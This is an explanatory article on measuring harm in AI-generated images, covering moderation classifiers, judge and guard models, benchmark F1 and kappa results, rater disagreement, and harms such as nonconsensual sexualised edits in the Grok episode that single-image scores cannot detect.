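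The six image categories are the same ones that OpenAI listed in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* when it released the model in September 2024. The company said then that it was working on image support for more categories. Some of the definitions also fit text better than pictures. For example, "self-harm/intent" covers content in which the speaker expresses an intention to harm themselves, and a picture without words may not have a speaker.

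Because the services cover different harms, it helps to score images with more than one classifier. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that multimodal language models that can generate images produced more unsafe pictures than diffusion models did. It repeated the scoring with the multi-headed classifier and found the same trend. The second classifier was useful because it has a head for hateful images, while OpenAI's service doesn't score images for hate.

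### Judge models

A judge model is a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and replies in text) prompted to label an image. Its reply can be a paragraph, so researchers need a way to turn it into a score. *UnsafeBench* asked each judge about every image three times. The first prompt asked whether the image was safe, the second added the policy's definitions, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe. A smaller language model then sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and the majority result became the label.

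Several of these steps involve judgement calls. *UnsafeBench* counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", on the grounds that the image must have triggered the model's safeguards. That is reasonable, but it means a judge that refuses more often will report more harm. The wording also mattered, since GPT-4V, then the strongest judge in the test, did worse without the definitions.

A judge can also give answers that a yes-or-no classifier can't. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) object that NudeNet and Q16 don't show why, where or how far an image is harmful. They also found that these classifiers often label meaningless noise as safe, so a safeguard that ruined every picture would get an excellent safety score. Ruining pictures this way is an extreme form of semantic collapse, in which a safeguarded model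 produces an image unrelated to the prompt. Their judge therefore chooses between four labels (safe, partly harmful, fully harmful and not relevant), the last of which covers the ruined pictures.

### Classifiers that read the policy

General-purpose judges can be slow and may fail to apply the policy in the prompt. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) found that their base model could describe an image well, but its verdict hardly changed when they changed the rules. They trained it further to follow whatever policy it receives. LlavaGuard takes an image and a policy with nine categories, each listing what images may and may not show. It returns a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a short rationale.

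The model learns to follow a policy mainly through the way its training data was built. Helff and colleagues took images that people had labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to allow the category in question, and changed the label to safe. In other examples they allowed up to three unrelated categories and kept the label as unsafe. The same image could therefore have different correct labels, and the model had to use the policy to choose between them. With the same model, a hospital could allow medical images of wounds and a children's app could forbid them. Q16 can't do this without new training, because its definition of "negative" is fixed in two vectors.

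The rationale LlavaGuard gives for a verdict isn't good evidence of what led to that verdict, because the model was trained on rationales written to justify known answers. Another model wrote them after the researchers had given it the correct rating and category, which made the explanations more coherent. The researchers built LlavaGuard's image set by starting from the same database of morally rated pictures as Q16 and adding others from the web. The smaller version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image, or 75 seconds for a thousand, whereas GPT-4V took the *UnsafeBench* team about 50 minutes and cost them about $20.

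*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no rating with five ordered levels. Its guard models, called SafeAtlas Guard, can rate an image, a user's request about it, or an assistant's response. The prompt specifies which of these to rate and lists the permitted labels and 15 harm categories. After training the model to produce these labels as text, the researchers froze it and added a small component that treats the levels as a scale and estimates the probability that the risk lies above each of the four boundaries between them. In an invented example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10 add up to 2.25, so the expected level is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The component turns such estimates into a continuous score, which can rank two images within the same level.

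CLIP helped choose the data even here. Wang and colleagues started with more than 200 million photographs and a large set of generated images. They kept the images with a CLIP similarity above 0.3 to at least one of about 8,480 descriptions of harmful scenes or related phrases. This excluded any harmful image that didn't score above 0.3 for at least one description. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o then labelled the remaining images, and the researchers discarded those the two models labelled differently, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

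For requests and responses, the researchers kept the disagreements and used them to build the scale. Three existing guard models judged each item, and the researchers grouped the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels. The top and bottom levels are for unanimous verdicts, and the three between them are for different degrees of disagreement. When people compared pairs of items from different levels, they ranked them in the intended order 71 percent of the time, so the scale tracks perceived risk to some extent. But a middle level on this scale mainly means that the three models disagreed, whereas a middle severity level in Microsoft's filter means that the content itself is moderately harmful.

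## Do harm scores agree with people, and do people agree with each other?

*UnsafeBench* compared eight classifiers with the human labels on its roughly 10,000 images, 40 percent of which are unsafe. Five were conventional classifiers: Q16, the multi-headed classifier, NudeNet, the Stable Diffusion filter, and NSFW Detector, another small classifier built on CLIP. The other three were judge models: GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The judge models are well out of date, but the results are a useful baseline because researchers still use several of the smaller classifiers.

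The benchmark reports F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The hypothetical self-harm classifier in the first section, with 64 percent precision and 80 percent recall, has an F1 of 0.71. GPT-4V, the best of the eight, also scored 0.71 overall. LLaVA scored 0.55 and InstructBLIP 0.56, both slightly lower than the 0.57 that a classifier would get by flagging every image in the dataset, with 40 percent precision and 100 percent recall.

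The table gives the average F1 in each category for the classifiers that cover it. The three judges cover all eleven categories, so the second column lists only conventional classifiers.

| Category | Conventional classifiers that cover it | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | Q16, multi-headed | 0.77 | 0.84 (GPT-4V) |
| Sexual | Multi-headed, Stable Diffusion filter, NSFW Detector, NudeNet | 0.76 | 0.85 (GPT-4V) |
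| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.64 | 0.78 (GPT-4V) |
| Violence | Q16, multi-headed | 0.60 | 0.74 (GPT-4V) |
| Political | Q16, multi-headed | 0.56 | 0.78 (GPT-4V) |
| Deception | Q16 | 0.54 | 0.67 (GPT-4V) |
| Health | Q16 | 0.53 | 0.58 (LLaVA) |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.50 | 0.59 (GPT-4V, LLaVA) |
| Harassment | Q16, NSFW Detector | 0.43 | 0.68 (GPT-4V) |
| Spam | None | 0.36 | 0.54 (GPT-4V) |
| Hate | Q16, multi-headed | 0.35 | 0.53 (Q16) |

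Classifiers did best on sexual and shocking pictures, where the harm is mostly visible, and worst on hate, spam and harassment, which depend more on the image's target or purpose. But F1 scores aren't strictly comparable across categories, because they also depend on the share of unsafe images in each one.

A low F1 can result from different kinds of mistakes. On hate, Q16 missed 31 percent of the unsafe images and flagged 17 percent of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14 percent and flagged 43 percent. Both classifiers missed 58 of the hateful images, including some with tattooed swastikas. Combining Q16 with NudeNet, as researchers often do, gave an F1 of 0.67 across the categories the pair covers.

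Newer models still miss many hateful images. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 4,370 generated images that convey hateful stereotypes using cats, pigs and other characters in place of people. GPT-5.5 caught 73.9 percent, Q16 57.0 percent and LlavaGuard 28.0 percent, and all five detectors missed the same 10.4 percent. Q16 gave one racist caricature of a person a score of 0.73 and the same scene with a cat 0.34. Every image was hateful, so the test measures only recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

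### Why generated images were harder

Several classifiers tested in *UnsafeBench* did worse on AI-generated images than on pictures from the web. For sexual content, the F1 score of the Stable Diffusion filter fell from 0.83 on web pictures to 0.73 on generated ones, and that of NSFW Detector fell from 0.78 to 0.68. The multi-headed classifier, trained only on generated images, scored higher on generated images (0.82) than on web pictures (0.69). This suggests that training data matters more than any intrinsic difficulty in classifying generated images.

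The researchers grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity and found that many of the generated ones were in an artistic style and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took unsafe photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths, and also rearranged the photographs into grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The test was small, with only 17 photographs left after a check that the content had survived the change of style.

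Whether all of these were errors depends on the policy. The researchers treated an unsafe scene as unsafe in any style, but acknowledge this is an open question. A company that allows nudity in oil paintings would count some of the classifiers' "misses" as correct.

Training on the benchmark's labels helped a lot on the benchmark but much less on other datasets. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on 80 percent of the images and tested it on the rest, where it scored 0.84 and GPT-4V scored 0.72. On five other datasets, LLaVA averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V averaged 0.830. Some of LLaVA's lead on the benchmark probably came from learning the judgments of these particular annotators.

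### Requests for self-harm, pictures of violence

An image can also show a different kind of harm from the one the user requested. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,500 images from five open generators with their external filters off. Ordinary news captions produced 250 of the images, and prompts for five kinds of harm produced 250 each.

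Eight people rated the images, with at least four ratings per image. They rated each image as safe, mild, moderate or extreme for all five kinds of harm, whatever the prompt had asked for. The table shows the percentage of images rated mild or above.

| Prompt asked for | Sexual | Stereotypes | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News caption (harmless) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
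| Sexual content | **47.6** | 11.2 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 11.2 | **43.6** | 14.8 | 0.8 | 34.1 |
| Gore | 7.6 | 5.6 | **89.2** | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 2.4 | 71.9 | **34.5** | 2.4 |
| Hate | 0.4 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 0.0 | **46.0** |

Prompts for self-harm produced violent images about twice as often as images of self-harm, but the gap varied widely between generators. Violence appeared in 72 percent of the images that AbsoluteReality and FLUX.1-dev each made from these prompts, while self-harm appeared in only 4 percent of AbsoluteReality's images and 60 percent of FLUX.1-dev's. Both models could evidently draw injuries, but only FLUX.1-dev often made it clear that the person in the picture had caused them.

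Sorting these images by prompt would give about 250 images of self-harm, but raters saw self-harm in about 86. The overlap between categories also runs mostly in one direction. Raters found a third of the images from stereotype prompts hateful, but hate prompts rarely led to stereotypes, and gore prompts rarely led to self-harm. The columns for "violence" and "self-harm" don't rise and fall together, as they should if the two labels named the same thing inside these generators.

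### How much the moderation tools caught

Giakoumoglou and colleagues then compared the human ratings with the output of three moderation tools: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition, and Google's open model ShieldGemma. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98 / 30 | 65 / 71 | 10 / 20 |
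| Violence | 93 / 69 | 94 / 63 | 59 / 37 |
| Self-harm | 93 / 15 | 18 / 65 | 9 / 59 |
| Hate | 4 / 4 | 100 / 7 | 22 / 56 |
| Stereotypes | 5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 32 |

OpenAI's tool was rarely wrong when it flagged sexual content, violence or self-harm, but it missed most of the sexual and self-harm images. It has no hate score for images, so for hate and stereotypes the researchers used its highest score in any category. The 4 percent recall for hate is therefore the share of hateful images that the classifier flagged for sexual content, violence or self-harm.

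The low recall for self-harm is mostly a problem with the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5. OpenAI's self-harm score had an AUC of 0.95. It nearly always ranked harmful images above harmless ones but gave most of the harmful ones scores below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the results for stereotypes, where all three tools had an AUC just below 0.5.

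Precision and recall also depend on how severe human raters must find an image before it counts as harmful, even when the classifier stays the same. Raters put 94 images at mild or above, and the percentages for OpenAI's self-harm score fit 15 flags, 14 of them correct. When the researchers counted mild images as safe, precision fell from 93 to 80 percent, which fits 12 correct flags out of the same 15. For sexual content, the same change cut Rekognition's precision from 65 to 50 percent and raised its recall from 71 to 82 percent.

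OpenAI's service did better in a smaller check. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three classifiers with the agreed labels of two people, who marked 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The Stable Diffusion filter, which can flag only sexual content, matched their labels on 59.0 percent of the images, the multi-headed classifier on 73.5 percent and OpenAI's service on 89.2 percent. Unlike kappa, these figures don't correct for agreement by chance.

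The 89.2 percent is compatible with the 15 percent recall for self-harm because the two tests measured different things. In the 400-image check, a classifier was right if it flagged an unsafe image for any reason, while Giakoumoglou and colleagues required the right category. When they ran OpenAI's tool on a larger set of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it flagged 73.2 percent of those from self-harm prompts as violence and 5.9 percent as self-harm. This would make little difference to a platform that blocks both categories, but a platform that wants to send people who ask for self-harm images to a helpline would miss nearly all of them.

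Harm scores can also disagree with people on images that don't depict anything. In a separate test with abstract or complicated prompts, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* found that 80 percent of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from unsafe prompts were garbled pixels or stray text. OpenAI's service labelled 99.4 percent of these damaged images as safe. The labels are fair for the images themselves, but they make the generator look safer than it is.

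### Comparing one kappa with another

All these results treat human labels as the correct answer. The three annotators for *UnsafeBench* had a kappa of 0.47, which is usually called moderate agreement, while the two annotators of the 400 images had a kappa of 0.786. Expertise probably doesn't explain the gap, since the *UnsafeBench* annotators were the researchers themselves and the other two had advanced degrees in computer science or related fields and experience of similar work.

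The number of possible labels is a more likely cause. Besides safe and unsafe, *UnsafeBench* had a third label for unclear pictures, which annotators eventually gave to 29 percent of the generated images. The 400-image check had only two labels. Leaving out difficult images can also raise kappa. *DiSCO* (2026), a paper on making generators safer, reports a kappa of 0.741 among three annotators who labelled 562 images, but the calculation leaves out 52 that at least one of them marked "uncertain". All three agreed on 81 percent of the remaining 510.

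The kinds of harm differ too. *UnsafeBench* has eleven categories, including spam, deception and health, while the 400 images came from prompts for five more familiar kinds. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured kappa separately for each kind of harm, with the same people and the same images:

| Kind of harm | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Violence | 0.85 |
| Sexual | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 |
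| Hate | 0.61 |

The raters disagreed, for example, about an image of a rally with British flags. The flag alone doesn't make a picture hateful, but they disagreed about whether the rest of the scene suggested hostility to outsiders. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might well have disagreed more.

Annotators also agree less when the harm depends on someone's purpose. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, reports an average kappa of 0.63 for maliciously edited pictures. Annotators often couldn't tell the purpose of an edit from the result, especially if the change was small. The average kappa was 0.85 for contextual safety, another part of the benchmark.

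The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. The annotators for *AnimalFarm* agreed on 96.0 percent of the labels, but 95.9 percent of the images they labelled were hateful. Two people who each labelled images hateful at that rate at random would agree on 0.959² + 0.041² = 92.1 percent. Kappa would then be (0.960 − 0.921) / (1 − 0.921), or about 0.49, almost the same as for *UnsafeBench*. A difference in kappa between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that one group of annotators was more careful than the other.

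### Why 637 people rated images as harmful

Groups of two or three annotators are too small to show whether different kinds of people see different harms. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DIVE, to find out. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the prompts that produced them. They used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

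The overall reliability of the ratings in DIVE was 0.24, on the same scale as kappa. This is very low, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They took them from a public challenge to find unsafe images and gave priority to those on which the person who submitted the pair and five trained raters had disagreed. Easy cases are therefore rare in DIVE, and the figure is a poor guide to how often people disagree over ordinary pictures.

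The raters also left 5,372 comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Just a Strange Pic* to find the reasons behind the ratings. Many of these reasons fell outside the form's categories of bias, sexual content and violence. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of those concerned violent content, but the next largest group concerned images that the raters had marked as not harmful. Another 168 comments expressed confusion. Red paint that looked like blood frightened some people, and others read a distorted face as a sign of pain when it was probably a fault in the generator.

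Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. They described racist prompts that had led to innocent pictures, and they sometimes treated a mismatch between prompt and picture as harmful. A classifier that is given only the image can't reproduce a judgement about the prompt. Raters also tended to focus on nudity over other concerns, so they might comment only on the nudity in a sexualised picture that also contained a stereotype.

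The comments represent the raters unevenly. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, over a third of the total. Wang, Díaz and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the moral values in each comment, and found slightly less agreement on images that prompted comments about care or purity. That finding is tentative, because when they tested the labelling method on posts that people had already labelled, only 31 percent of its "purity" labels were correct.

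On average, people thought images would be more harmful to others than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women rated harm to themselves higher than men did, at 0.98 against 0.77. The gap between the two scores also differed between men and women, and this difference stayed nearly the same when Wang, Díaz and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, which suggests that images depicting women were not the main cause. Annotators who are asked only whether an image is harmful must each choose whose harm to consider.

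### Noise or information?

The usual way to deal with disagreement is to take a majority vote or an average. That makes sense if disagreement is noise, meaning that all raters are trying to measure the same harm and each makes random errors. With enough raters the errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of a single one:

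$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.24, the average of five raters' scores would have a reliability of 1.2 / 1.96 = 0.61, and the average of 25 would reach 0.89. If this is the right way to see the problem, DIVE's low figure mainly means that researchers need larger groups of raters.

Some of the disagreement is surely noise, because people misread pictures, lose concentration and click the wrong button. Rastogi and colleagues tried to limit this by including five plainly harmless pairs, such as a photograph of a dog, and by checking for raters who worked too fast or answered in fixed patterns. They excluded the raters they judged careless from the main analysis, but the reliability was still only 0.24.

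The opposing view is that disagreement carries information about the picture or the person rating it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) summarises research that holds this view, including work on chatbot safety in which raters' demographics systematically predicted their disagreements. In its own study, experts judged the safety of AI in mental health. The paper attributes their disagreements to different professional frameworks and values, so more careful rating wouldn't remove those disagreements.

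DIVE gives this view some support, though the demographic effects are modest. The chance that a randomly chosen woman scores harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man scores harm to himself is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance is 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. Young Black raters agreed with each other 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. But if their agreement with everyone else was close to the overall 0.24, their agreement with each other would be only about 0.33, and most of the disagreement would be between people of the same age group and ethnicity.

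Small average differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, since real evaluations often use three to five raters, and compared panels from one group with panels from everyone else. Of the 450 bias-related pairs, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6 percent) that the other panels tended to pass, though the dataset is full of borderline cases. More raters wouldn't remove this difference, because a larger panel only gives a more precise average for the same mix of people.

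For one prompt-image pair, whose prompt involved a racial slur, every Black rater labelled the image safe and everyone else labelled it unsafe. A majority vote would have hidden this split by labelling the image unsafe, and a small panel might have agreed unanimously on either label, depending on its members. Wang, Díaz and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual pattern, since Black raters gave higher harm scores on average. A rule that adjusted scores by group would therefore have widened the disagreement in this case.

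Annotators can disagree even without demographic differences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10 and 20 percent of the items in a text dataset, and even models from the same family disagreed. Models can learn different standards in training, but unclear rules and ambiguous items probably explain part of the disagreement, and they would affect people too.

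On this evidence, which view is right depends on the kind of harm. For violence and nudity, where kappa is around 0.85, a majority vote loses little information. For hate and stereotypes, disagreement often has an identifiable cause, such as a flag whose meaning depends on the setting, and a single label hides that cause. Researchers can avoid this loss with little effort by publishing every rating, as DIVE does, so that readers can tell an image with three votes out of five from one with all five.

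Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the trained raters who had applied a safety policy to the same pairs. The two classifiers and the trained raters all called 68 percent of the bias-related pairs safe, compared with 38 percent of the sexual pairs and 35 percent of the violent ones. Measured against DIVE's more varied raters, all three missed bias especially often. Part of the gap arises because the researchers used the higher of each person's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others, and people tend to rate harm to others higher. But the trained raters missed bias as well, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would miss the same cases.

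## Which harms cannot be seen in a single image?

Even a classifier that agreed perfectly with human raters would miss harms that depend on facts outside the picture. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Five days later, a woman demanded that a sexualised picture of her be deleted and wrote that she had not given permission. A classifier could reasonably give both pictures the same score for sexual content, even though only the second was abusive, because the woman had not agreed to it.

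### Consent and identity

Users of the social network X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. According to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the account posted over 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Their article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model was probably OpenAI's moderation service.

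The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days were sexualised. The centre counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, and the widely quoted total of 23,000 is extrapolated from them. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

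Neither total shows how many images were made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the centre did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people Grok had invented. Musk's bikini picture would have met the centre's definition. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) has the same limitation because it measured clothing, finding people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images.

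Scoring consent requires knowing whether the image began as a photograph, whether the person in it is real and identifiable, how old they are, and whether they agreed to this particular change. The company knows whether the image began as a photograph, because the photograph is part of the request. It can't reliably tell from the pixels whether the person is real and identifiable, since a good generated portrait looks like a photograph of a real person. It usually has no record of agreement unless it asks for one.

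Sometimes the harm depends on who the person in the image is. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a photo of a Holocaust survivor. A symbol detector might flag the swastika, but it would return the same result for any other woman.

### What the law asks about

A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 makes consent part of the definition of the offence. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must be for that generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph does not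 count as consent to an AI edit of it.

This ban does not cover a nude picture of an invented adult, but it does cover one that puts a real woman's face on the same body without her consent. A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and whether or not the material shows an identifiable child, though it leaves room for some defences under national law.

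The ban may not apply to all of the Grok pictures, because many showed people in bikinis, and an opaque bikini covers the intimate parts. Whether such an edit counts will depend on how regulators and courts read "intimate parts". A nudity classifier would be a poor guide to compliance because it would flag lawful pictures of invented or consenting adults and give no information about consent for the rest.

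The ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small companies.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. The regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. In the October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to the duties on illegal content and announced no finding on them. If it finds a breach, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

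### Stereotypes across a set of images

A single image can convey a stereotype, as the racist caricatures in *AnimalFarm* do, but other stereotypes appear only across many images generated from the same prompt. One image of a male surgeon is unobjectionable, but a generator that depicts nearly every surgeon as a man gives users a distorted view of the profession.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, measure this over a whole set. They sort the people in the images into n groups and calculate how far the shares are from an equal split:

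$$D = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of group i. H is the entropy, which is largest when all groups are the same size and zero when everyone belongs to one group. D is therefore 0 for an equal split and 1 for a set with only one group.

Suppose that a generator makes 100 images of surgeons, 90 of them men and 10 women. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and log 2 is 0.693. The score is 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53. Other splits give these scores:

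| Men | Women | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.19 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

The score would be the same if 90 of the surgeons were women, so it measures the size of the imbalance but not its direction. Combining images from different prompts can also hide a stereotype. If the generator depicts 90 of 100 surgeons as men and 90 of 100 nurses as women, the combined set has 100 men and 100 women and scores 0.

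Using an equal split as the standard is a value judgment. A company might prefer to match the actual workforce. If three-quarters of surgeons were men, the gap between the generated set and the workforce would be 0.07, compared with 0.37 for an equal split, both before dividing by log n. So a scorer needs all the images for a prompt, a label for each person in them, and a decision about which shares would be fair.

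*T2ISafety* uses a vision-language model to label gender, age and race, and these labels are a weak point. Their agreement with human labels on images from one generator, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for gender, 0.44 for age and only 0.32 for race. The benchmark also found the largest imbalances in race, with a score of 0.83 for the generator PixArt-α, so these results depend on its least reliable labels. The score also depends on the number of groups, which is two for gender and five for race. A 90–10 split scores 0.53 with two groups, but 0.80 with five if the other three are absent.

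The gender results are more reliable. Scores range from 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.394 for Show-o, which corresponds to a gender split of about 85 to 15. The prompts describe people by their character, appearance, activities or illnesses, but not their occupations, so a model could score well and still draw only male surgeons.

A filter that judges one image at a time can make a set of images less balanced. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, a Google study, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined a filter that would block the most sexual 5 percent of 40,904 generated images. Among images from prompts that did not mention gender, it would have blocked 4.8 percent of those showing women and 3.1 percent of those showing men. The researchers suggest correcting the balance across the whole set. If 8 of 10 images show men, the system could reject three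 of those at random, even though nothing is wrong with them individually, and generate more until the numbers are equal.

### False events and missing context

A deceptive picture may contain nothing graphic. A realistic image of a polling station with a "closed" notice on its door could stop people from voting if it were posted as a photograph on the morning of an election. To recognise the deception, a scorer would need the accompanying claim, a way to check it, and an indication of whether viewers know that the image is generated. *T2ISafety* has 44 categories, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves misinformation such as deepfakes underexplored.

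EU law now addresses part of this by requiring providers to mark generated images as artificial in a machine-readable format. The grace period for older systems ended on the day the ban on sexual images began. If the mark survives, a platform that reads it can identify the image of the polling station as generated. But the mark gives no information about the caption, and a real photograph of a different polling station would mislead voters just as much without any mark.

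Missing context can also make a legitimate image look like a violation, as with the first-aid slide. A newspaper's picture of a bombing or a history book's picture of a massacre can be misjudged in the same way. To avoid this mistake, a scorer would need to know where the image will appear, who will see it and what text will go with it.

A generated image can raise both problems at once. The violence in an invented scene of a historical massacre might be acceptable in a lesson, but the image could still mislead pupils who take it for a photograph from the time. The company that runs the generator may be unable to tell how an image will be used, because users can download an image made for one purpose and publish it for another.

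### When the image is worse than the prompt

Harm amplification occurs when an image is more harmful than its prompt asked for. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used harmless news captions as prompts, and a few produced images with harmful stereotypes. Hao and colleagues likewise distinguish between harm that a system produces accidentally from a neutral prompt and harm that a user intended.

An image's score alone can't show whether the generator added sexual content or toned down what the user requested. Suppose a classifier gives two images the same sexual-content score of 0.60. The first was generated from a prompt for a nurse on her break, which scores 0.02 as text, and the second from a prompt for pornography, which scores 0.95. Subtracting the prompt's score from the image's gives 0.58 for the first, where the generator added sexual content that nobody had requested, and −0.35 for the second,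 where it made the result milder than the request. The first result is a reason to change the generator, while the second may be evidence of a safeguard partly working.

The subtraction assumes that both scores are on the same scale, but often they aren't. A 0.60 from a text classifier can mean something different from a 0.60 from an image classifier. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the prompt's rank among many prompts with the image's rank among many images, but not for categories that are scored only in text. For example, OpenAI's moderation service scores hate in text but not in images, so every hateful picture would appear less hateful than its prompt.

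Finding out whether amplification affects some groups more than others requires a further comparison. Hao and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as a male and a female doctor in an office. The sexual-content filter would have blocked 1.2 percent of the images from the female prompts and 2.4 percent of those from the male ones. They found the reverse for prompts that left gender open, so the choice of prompts can determine which gender a model seems to sexualise more.

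When a user uploads a photograph, assessing the result also requires comparing it with the original. Under the EU ban, for example, changing an image does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown. Correcting the colours in a nude photograph would presumably not count, but nobody could tell from the finished picture alone that only the colours had changed.

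Comparing prompts with images would not have caught most of what happened with Grok. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that simple requests had been enough to produce the images. Users who asked for a woman in a bikini generally got one, so there was little amplification to measure, and neither the request nor the image showed that the woman had not consented.

### Do other safeguards cover these harms?

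A defender of image scores can reply that nobody designed them to detect consent, fairness or truth, and that other safeguards address those concerns. Hao and colleagues describe output filters as one layer among several. Developers can also remove material from the training data, adjust the model or screen prompts. Product rules, user complaints and the law provide further safeguards.

The Grok case partly supports this. On 8 January X restricted image generation on its network to paying users, and the following week it said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. X used a rule about real people, which did not require a classifier that could recognise consent. The rule is cruder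 than a test of consent because it also stops users from editing pictures of themselves in this way.

But the other safeguards had large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not extend to its app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation.

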